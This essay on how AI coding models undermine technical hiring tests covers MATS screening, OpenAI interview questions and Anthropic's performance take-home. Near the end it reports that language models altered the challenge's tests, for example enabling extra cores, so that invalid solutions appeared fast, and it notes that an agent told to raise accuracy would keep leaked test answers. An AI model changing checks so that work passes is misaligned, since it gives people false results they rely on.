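A correlation of 0.3 is close to the validity of an average work sample, and at that level the screen rejects half of the best applicants. An employer willing to spend 27 hours interviewing to find one more of these applicants should let more people through the screen. In practice, the employer would find fewer good candidates in that time, because interviewers make mistakes too.

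The damage to the programme is smaller than you might expect from the number of lost candidates, because it can fill their places with the next best people. Suppose the interviews identify ability perfectly. If the programme interviewed everyone, the people it chose would average 2.0 standard deviations above the typical applicant. With the 0.3 screen, the average would fall to about 1.7. If the programme saved the same hours by interviewing 600 people at random, the average would be 1.4. So even a mediocre screen recovers about half of what the programme would lose by choosing interviewees at random.

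Growth therefore makes screening more attractive. In 2018 OpenAI's safety team might have waited six months for another candidate like Ziegler, but MATS can fill its cohort from the 600 people who pass. Most of the loss falls on the rejected applicants, and on the field if they give up.

MATS has a little evidence on wrongly rejected applicants. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports on 14 people who failed the central screen in 2026 but were in Neel Nanda's training programme. Eight of them made a stream's final list, mostly through Nanda's separate process. MATS also let through 118 other low-scoring applicants, of whom 11% made a final list, compared with 19% of everyone who reached the empirical streams.

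If 11% of the 1,600 people screened out were equally good, that would be about 180 people, more than a cohort. The true number is probably much lower, because the 118 may well have been stronger than most of those MATS rejected. Still, the cutoff evidently excluded some people mentors would have wanted.

### One application, then separate tests

For the winter 2022 cohort, MATS (then called SERI MATS) assessed applicants separately for each mentor's stream, with selection questions that could be "quite hard". Summer 2026 was the first cohort with a central review. A language model removed applicants who clearly fell short, and grading then decided which of the rest, about 600, could apply to streams. Growth is probably the reason for the change, since mentors would take a long time to read 2,200 applications, but this is an inference.

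The central review saved time for mentors more than for applicants. According to *Applying to MATS*, the general application took one to two hours, so 2,200 people spent 2,200 to 4,400 hours on it in total. Those who advanced then faced reference checks, coding tests, work tests or interviews, depending on their streams. The newer MATS residency, which accepts up to 30 people a year, also has a common first stage. For the winter 2027 intake, MATS planned to give shortlisted candidates an interview or a paid work test, depending on their track and research area.

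A common score has to suit streams that want different people. MATS gave machine-learning engineering 50% of the weight in the technical part of its score, more than any other skill. In the MATS analysis, the weights that would have best predicted the streams' choices gave it zero. The improvement over the existing weights was small enough to be due to chance, and streams may choose badly, so this is a weak reason to ignore the skill. The analysis recommends trying separate scores for different kinds of stream.

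MATS multiplied an applicant's research-skills score by 0.6 if their experience was far from the streams' topics. A physicist who had worked on noisy measurements could lose points this way before any mentor saw the application. An expert reader might have noticed that this work was good preparation for evaluating language models.

Shared tests save candidates from repeating similar work. Anthropic and OpenAI's joint take-home counted for both companies' mentors, and candidates can reuse a CodeSignal score. But when a shared test gives a wrong result, it affects every application that relies on it. Suppose five programmes each use a different screen, and each screen passes a certain good candidate half the time. The candidate has a 97% chance of passing at least one if the errors are independent, but only a 50% chance if all five programmes rely on the same score.

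### Changes with other causes

Several changes happened while the field was growing but probably had other causes. Jones wrote in 2021 that Anthropic made no hard distinction between researchers and engineers, and that the boundary was disappearing at every industrial lab Jones knew. The reason was technical, as even a prototype now needed serious engineering, so researchers could no longer write a rough version and leave the rest to someone else.

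METR's decision to merge its job listings fits this explanation at least as well as it fits growth. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) also covers leaders of research streams, and says earlier applicants don't need to apply again. A single listing does save METR from reading three applications from the same person, but METR also says it would rather review a larger pool than miss a promising candidate, which suggests it wasn't trying to reduce its reading. It was hiring mainly for a team that runs and improves its evaluations, and wanted software engineering and research execution more than research science.

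Rohin Shah described a similar shift at Google DeepMind in his interview with Wiblin on 4 December 2025. He said that over the previous year or two, his team had come to need people who "just want to do the obvious thing and land it" more than people who look for the ideal solution and write a paper about it. He attributed this shift towards software engineering to the difficulty of changing Gemini, not to the number of applicants. AI coding models were also improving over the same period, and they changed the tests for separate reasons.

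Shah's remarks support testing software skill more thoroughly, but not exclusively. He still wanted research taste and machine-learning skill, because somebody has to measure whether a new safety feature works. That requires building a good evaluation and not overfitting the feature to it.

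## How coding models changed what the tests measure

A coding test can distinguish between candidates only if they submit different work. Once an AI model can finish the task within the time limit, any candidate can paste in the instructions and submit the model's solution, so the score reveals little about the candidate.

As coding models improve, test scores become less informative about candidates' own skill, slowly at first and then quickly. Suppose candidates' own scores follow a bell curve, and each person submits the better of their own solution and a coding model's. When the model beats half the candidates, that half tie, but the scores still correlate at 0.86 with candidates' own skill. The correlation drops to 0.41 when the model beats 95% of candidates, and to 0.22 when it beats 99%. An employer that hires only the top few percent may notice nothing until the model passes its cutoff,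 because until then the ties are among people it would have rejected anyway.

A ban on AI causes a different problem if some candidates ignore it. An honest candidate in the middle of the field then finishes behind people who wrote no code themselves.

### Interview questions as a test for models

OpenAI had early evidence of this because it tested its models on its own interview questions. To find out how close they were to automating AI research, it built a test from 97 multiple-choice questions and 18 coding problems from its research engineer interviews.

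OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that GPT-4o scored 61% on the multiple-choice questions, counting its most common answer over 32 tries, and solved 95% of the coding problems in at least one of 100 tries. The coding count is generous because a model that solved each problem on only 3% of its tries would get the same score. But according to OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), the interview coding problems come with automatic checks. A candidate with a model could therefore also generate 100 solutions and submit one that passed.

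The o1 model beat GPT-4o by 18% on the multiple-choice questions and by 10% on the coding problems, this time with a single try at each problem. According to OpenAI's *o3-mini system card*, the next model solved 92% of the coding problems on a single try. In 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reported near-perfect coding scores and described the test as apparently saturated, meaning too easy to show any difference between models. The test would also show little difference between candidates who used these models.

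OpenAI cautioned that the questions take about an hour, while real machine-learning research takes from a month to more than a year. The same o3 model completed only 44% of tasks taken from OpenAI employees' code changes, and the best model in that comparison scored 24% on replicating research papers. Later that year, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) used code changes and paper replication to measure progress towards automating research. Models have improved a great deal since, so these scores are out of date. But the interview questions were the first of these tests to become useless, probably because they were short and self-contained, and a machine could check the answers.

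### Anthropic's take-home for performance engineers

The best documented case of models beating a hiring test comes from Anthropic's performance engineers, who make the company's models train and run faster. They work on infrastructure rather than safety, but their test had about the same length and format as many safety take-homes. Tristan Hume, who designed the test, describes what happened in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*, which Anthropic published in January 2026.

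In November 2023, Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus and had too few of these engineers. Hume asked people on Twitter to get in touch, and the team couldn't interview all the promising candidates who replied. Hume then spent two weeks writing a four-hour take-home. Anthropic generally asked candidates to do take-homes without AI, but this one allowed it because engineers would use AI on the job and Hume expected a longer problem to be hard for a model to solve completely.

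Candidates had to speed up a program on an imaginary chip, which Hume simulated in Python. The chip resembled an accelerator, the kind of processor used to train AI models. The score was the number of clock cycles (the chip's smallest steps in time) the program needed.

The chip offers two main ways to save cycles. A vector instruction applies the same operation to eight numbers at once. Parallel instructions let different parts of the chip, such as the part that loads numbers from memory and the part that does arithmetic, work in the same cycle. In an ordinary processor, as the AI engineer trirpi explains, the hardware determines which instructions can run together, but on this chip the program has to specify them.

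A tiny example is a program that loads 24 numbers, adds 5 to each and stores the results. Doing this one number at a time takes 3 × 24, or 72 cycles. With vector instructions, the program handles three groups of eight numbers, A, B and C, in 9 cycles. Adding parallel instructions reduces that to 5:

| Cycle | Load | Add | Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | | |
| 2 | B | A | |
| 3 | C | B | A |
| 4 | | C | B |
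| 5 | | | C |

The real task was harder because the numbers the program needed depended on its earlier results. The program moves 256 inputs down a binary tree, in which each node leads to two others. According to the challenge's documentation on Mintlify, at each node the program scrambles the input with the node's value, then goes left or right depending on whether the result is even or odd. After a few rounds, the inputs are scattered across the tree, so the values for eight inputs are in different places in memory and one vector instruction can't fetch them.

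### Was the test predictive?

About 1,000 people completed the take-home over the next year and a half, and it helped Anthropic hire dozens of engineers. Hume writes that it "proved predictive," citing one of the first candidates, who scored far above everyone else, started work in February 2024, and soon found a way around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Hume adds that several of the team's best performers were hired straight out of undergraduate degrees because of the test.

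The first example is better evidence than most anecdotes because the high score came before the success. But it is one person, and Hume chose which successes to report. If Anthropic had hired 40 of the 1,000 at random, about four would have come from the most able tenth, and a manager could have told impressive stories about them too. Hume gives no correlation between scores and later performance. The undergraduates suggest that the test found some people a CV screen would have rejected, which is useful even if it ranked candidates poorly.

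### Two versions and two models

By May 2025, over half of the candidates would have scored higher by giving the whole task to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the test still picked out the best ones. Then Hume tried an early version of Claude Opus 4, and it did better than almost every candidate had within the four-hour limit.

The problem had more depth than anyone could explore in that time, so Hume found the point where Claude Opus 4 began to struggle and made it the start of version 2. The new version had cleaner, faster starting code and dropped a part on dividing work between several processor cores, which Claude had already solved. Hume also cut the time limit to two hours, mainly because candidates took weeks to find a free half-day.

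Version 2 rewarded clever ideas more than debugging or writing a lot of code. This moved it closer to a kind of problem Hume had set out to avoid, in which everything depends on one insight. Version 2 lasted several months, until an early copy of Claude Opus 4.5 reached the passing score in under an hour. The model then stopped because it concluded that memory speed made further progress impossible. Most people concluded the same. When Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it found the trick, and after two hours it had matched the best result by a human, who had relied heavily on Claude 4.

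| Solution | Cycles | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Starting code of the version Anthropic later released | 147,734 | 1 |
| Starting code of version 2 | 18,532 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4, many hours | 2,164 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, casual session (about the best human result in 2 hours) | 1,790 | 83 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 2 hours with extra computation | 1,579 | 94 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 11.5 hours with extra computation | 1,487 | 99 |
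| Claude Opus 4.5, many hours in an improved setup | 1,363 | 108 |

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reported that the model scored higher within two hours than any human candidate ever had. According to a footnote, the score was the best of several parallel attempts. With unlimited time, people were still ahead in January 2026. Hume writes that the fastest human solution was much faster than anything Claude had produced, but Anthropic did not disclose how fast it was.

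Some arithmetic in Tejo's *Taking on Anthropic's Public Performance Engineering Interview Challenge* helps explain the trick. The 256 inputs each visit 16 nodes, which makes 4,096 values to fetch. The chip can load two per cycle, so fetching each value separately takes at least 2,048 cycles, however good the rest of the program is. Claude Opus 4 got stuck just above this minimum. In *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*, dmytro ran Google's Gemini 3 Pro in a loop that kept changing the best programs found so far. It got stuck there too, reaching 2,160 cycles in half an hour for about $3 and then barely improving.

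To get below the floor, the program has to avoid some of the loads. The top three levels of the tree contain only seven nodes, so the program can keep all seven loaded and pick the right one by calculation. The inputs pass through these levels twice, so 6 of the 16 rounds need no loads, and the floor falls to 1,280 cycles. Version 2 rewarded this kind of insight, such as noticing that the top of a tree is small.

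### The failed redesign and the puzzles

Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI. Hume didn't want to, partly because a ban is hard to enforce and partly because people still did important work alongside Claude, so a test that allowed AI should be able to show who did that well. Others suggested passing only candidates who clearly beat Claude working alone. But people spent about half of the two hours understanding the problem, so someone trying to steer Claude would always be catching up with what it had done, and the best strategy might be to sit back and watch.

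Hume first tried a harder problem from real work, which was to transpose data (turn the rows of a table into columns) without causing bank conflicts. A chip's memory is divided into banks, and a bank conflict occurs when requests to the same bank have to wait for each other. Claude Opus 4.5 avoided the problem by rearranging the whole calculation so that the data could stay where it was. Hume changed the task to rule this out. Claude seemed stuck at first, but it solved the new version when given more time to think. Engineers have struggled with bank conflicts for years, and Hume suspects that Claude had learned from a lot of their work.

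Version 3 is a set of puzzles inspired by Zachtronics' programming games, and was no longer meant to resemble the job. Candidates write programs in a tiny, very restrictive instruction set, using as few instructions as possible. This requires unusual methods. For example, a program with nowhere to store a number can keep track of whether a signal has arrived by running one loop before the signal and another after it.

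Hume deliberately provided no debugging tools. Candidates can print out what their program is doing or have a model build them a proper debugger in a few minutes, and the test partly measures which they choose. Claude Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried on it, and colleagues who knew the problem less well than Hume could still beat the model.

Hume regrets losing the realism, but that loss may not have made the test worse at predicting performance. In revised estimates from hiring research, general ability tests predict performance about as well on average as realistic work samples. Hume's early evidence is encouraging, though it comes without figures. Candidates with better past work tended to score higher on the puzzles, and one of the team's most capable engineers outscored every candidate.

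### Later models

No results for later models on the puzzles are public, but the older take-home, which Anthropic released publicly, gives some idea of how much models have improved. Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* describes an investment firm's public leaderboard, with reference results from several models. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 1,378 cycles in three hours without help, close to what Claude Opus 4.5 had managed with many hours of extra computation. Claude Fable 5 reached 999 in four hours. That is well below 1,280, so it must have avoided more loads than the top three levels allow.

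Each result comes from a single run, and people have been publishing solutions to the puzzles since January 2026, so newer models may have seen some of them in training. This objection is weaker for ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark designed around unfamiliar problems. The software company Vellum quotes verified ARC-AGI-3 scores of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026. The puzzles relied on models being weak at unfamiliar problems, and models are quickly getting better at these. It would be surprising if the strongest models of December 2026 still failed most of the puzzles.

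### Other ways to redesign a test

Employers outside AI safety face the same problem. *Four Years of GenAI* (Mahmoud, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 people who hire software engineers, in ten countries. Fourteen had changed how they judge candidates because of AI, and half let candidates use it in technical interviews. Only 27% were very or extremely confident that they could tell real skill from AI-assisted work. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited it through their own networks. Even with a random sample of this size, the true share of such employers that allow AI in interviews could be anywhere from 31% to 69%. The respondents also described entry-level software jobs, so their answers are more useful as a list of ideas than as a measure of how common each one is.

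The most common change was to watch candidates work with AI. One interviewer has them share their screen to see how they write prompts, and another replaced whiteboard interviews with pair programming. Watching makes it obvious how much of the reasoning is the candidate's own, and it solves the problem of secret AI use better than a ban does. But it again puts candidates under the stress of being watched, and it takes too much staff time for an early hiring stage.

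Hume's team also has a live interview question, written in 2023 around an unusual problem from Hume's own work. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. The team still used the question in January 2026 because its other live questions were no harder for a model. Such a question can still distinguish stronger candidates from weaker ones if they answer it without AI, but it then measures how they work without a tool they will use every day.

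Asking candidates to explain their code takes less effort, because the employer can do it after a take-home and only with the best candidates. Some of the survey's respondents said this is hard to fake, even with AI. It tests whether candidates understand the solution, not whether they wrote it. Understanding may matter more for a research engineer, because an engineer who understands an agent's code can notice when it doesn't match the experiment. A candidate could still spend an evening studying the model's solution and learn to defend it. The interviewer can make that harder by changing the task during the conversation and asking what would break.

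Employers can also test how well candidates direct and check agents. Apollo Research wants engineers to use agents daily, so a test without them would leave out a skill it is looking for. But Apollo's take-home is about as long as the version of Hume's test on which Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best human. If candidates may use agents, their scores need to depend on something an agent doesn't do well by itself.

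On the first day after Anthropic released its challenge, every solution below 1,300 cycles was invalid. According to the notes that accompany the code, a language model had changed the tests in each case to make the problem easier (Anthropic, 2026). For instance, if the simulator supported several processor cores but had only one switched on, a model might treat this as a bug and "fix" it, which made the program seem much faster. The people who submitted these solutions could have found the problem with a single command that lists changes to the test files. An employer could give candidates a suspiciously good result like this and ask whether they believe it.

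Agents can also check work, which limits how well tests of checking separate candidates. Suppose an employer plants 12 faults in a finished experiment and lets candidates use any agent. If the agent finds nine by itself, only the other three separate the candidates. A candidate with a 70% chance of finding each of those three would tie with or score below a candidate with a 40% chance about 35% of the time. If candidates had to find all 12 faults themselves, this would happen only 9% of the time. As models improve, employers need longer or harder tests to learn the same amount about candidates, and they have to run the current models on each test to interpret the scores.

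### What still depends on the person

Coding agents have changed how much time each skill saves. For example, an experiment might once have taken an engineer ten hours: six to write the code, two to check the result and two to decide what to run next. Someone who coded twice as fast would have saved three hours, or 30%. If an agent reduces the coding to one hour, the experiment takes five hours, and the faster coder saves only half an hour, or 10%. Someone who checks results twice as fast saves one hour in both cases, which used to be 10% of the total and is now 20%. A coding test could therefore measure speed perfectly and still predict less about experimental productivity than it did in 2023.

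Felix Rieseberg, a manager at Anthropic, stopped giving coding interviews in October 2026. In *Hunger beats tenure* (2026), he writes that they used to be a "weak but useful predictor", but that his most effective engineers now succeed regardless of how well they do on such tests. He sees fairly new engineers overtaking people who are probably better coders. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic manager drops coding interviews after realizing Claude is better at them* (2026), he has led engineering on the Claude website and desktop software, so his experience comes from products rather than research. His team had also passed coding interviews to be hired, and the resulting narrower range of coding skill (range restriction) could hide a link between skill and success.

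A person's contribution can also soon become unnecessary. Tejo had never worked with this type of chip and used AI models partly to learn about it. At about 2,700 cycles, the chatbots were no longer helpful, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, made no progress on its own. Tejo worked out a better way to overlap the steps and had the agent write it, which brought the count to 1,514. Correcting one line that the agent had got wrong brought it to 1,474, narrowly beating Anthropic's target of 1,487 for applicants. On Paradigm's leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 did far better without such guidance.

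The skill of choosing what to measure has lasted longer. *How we made claude.ai 3x faster in two weeks* (Wang, Attard and G., 2026) describes a project in which Claude worked on thousands of changes to Anthropic's website and desktop app. Claude could speed up anything it could measure, so the engineers concentrated on finding more things to measure, setting safeguards and steering the work. Loading time is a good target because users want pages to load sooner. Research results are often worse targets. In the truth-probe task, removing the leaked test answers lowers the accuracy. An agent told only to raise accuracy would have no reason to remove them, so somebody has to know that the lower number is the better result.

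Agents can also do part of this checking, though even strong models were unreliable in the studies of planted faults. According to Hume, performance engineers still debug hard problems, design systems, work out how to verify their correctness, and simplify Claude's code. Hume finds these skills hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. A paid work trial provides more of both than a two-hour task, so it is more attractive now than when writing code was most of the job.
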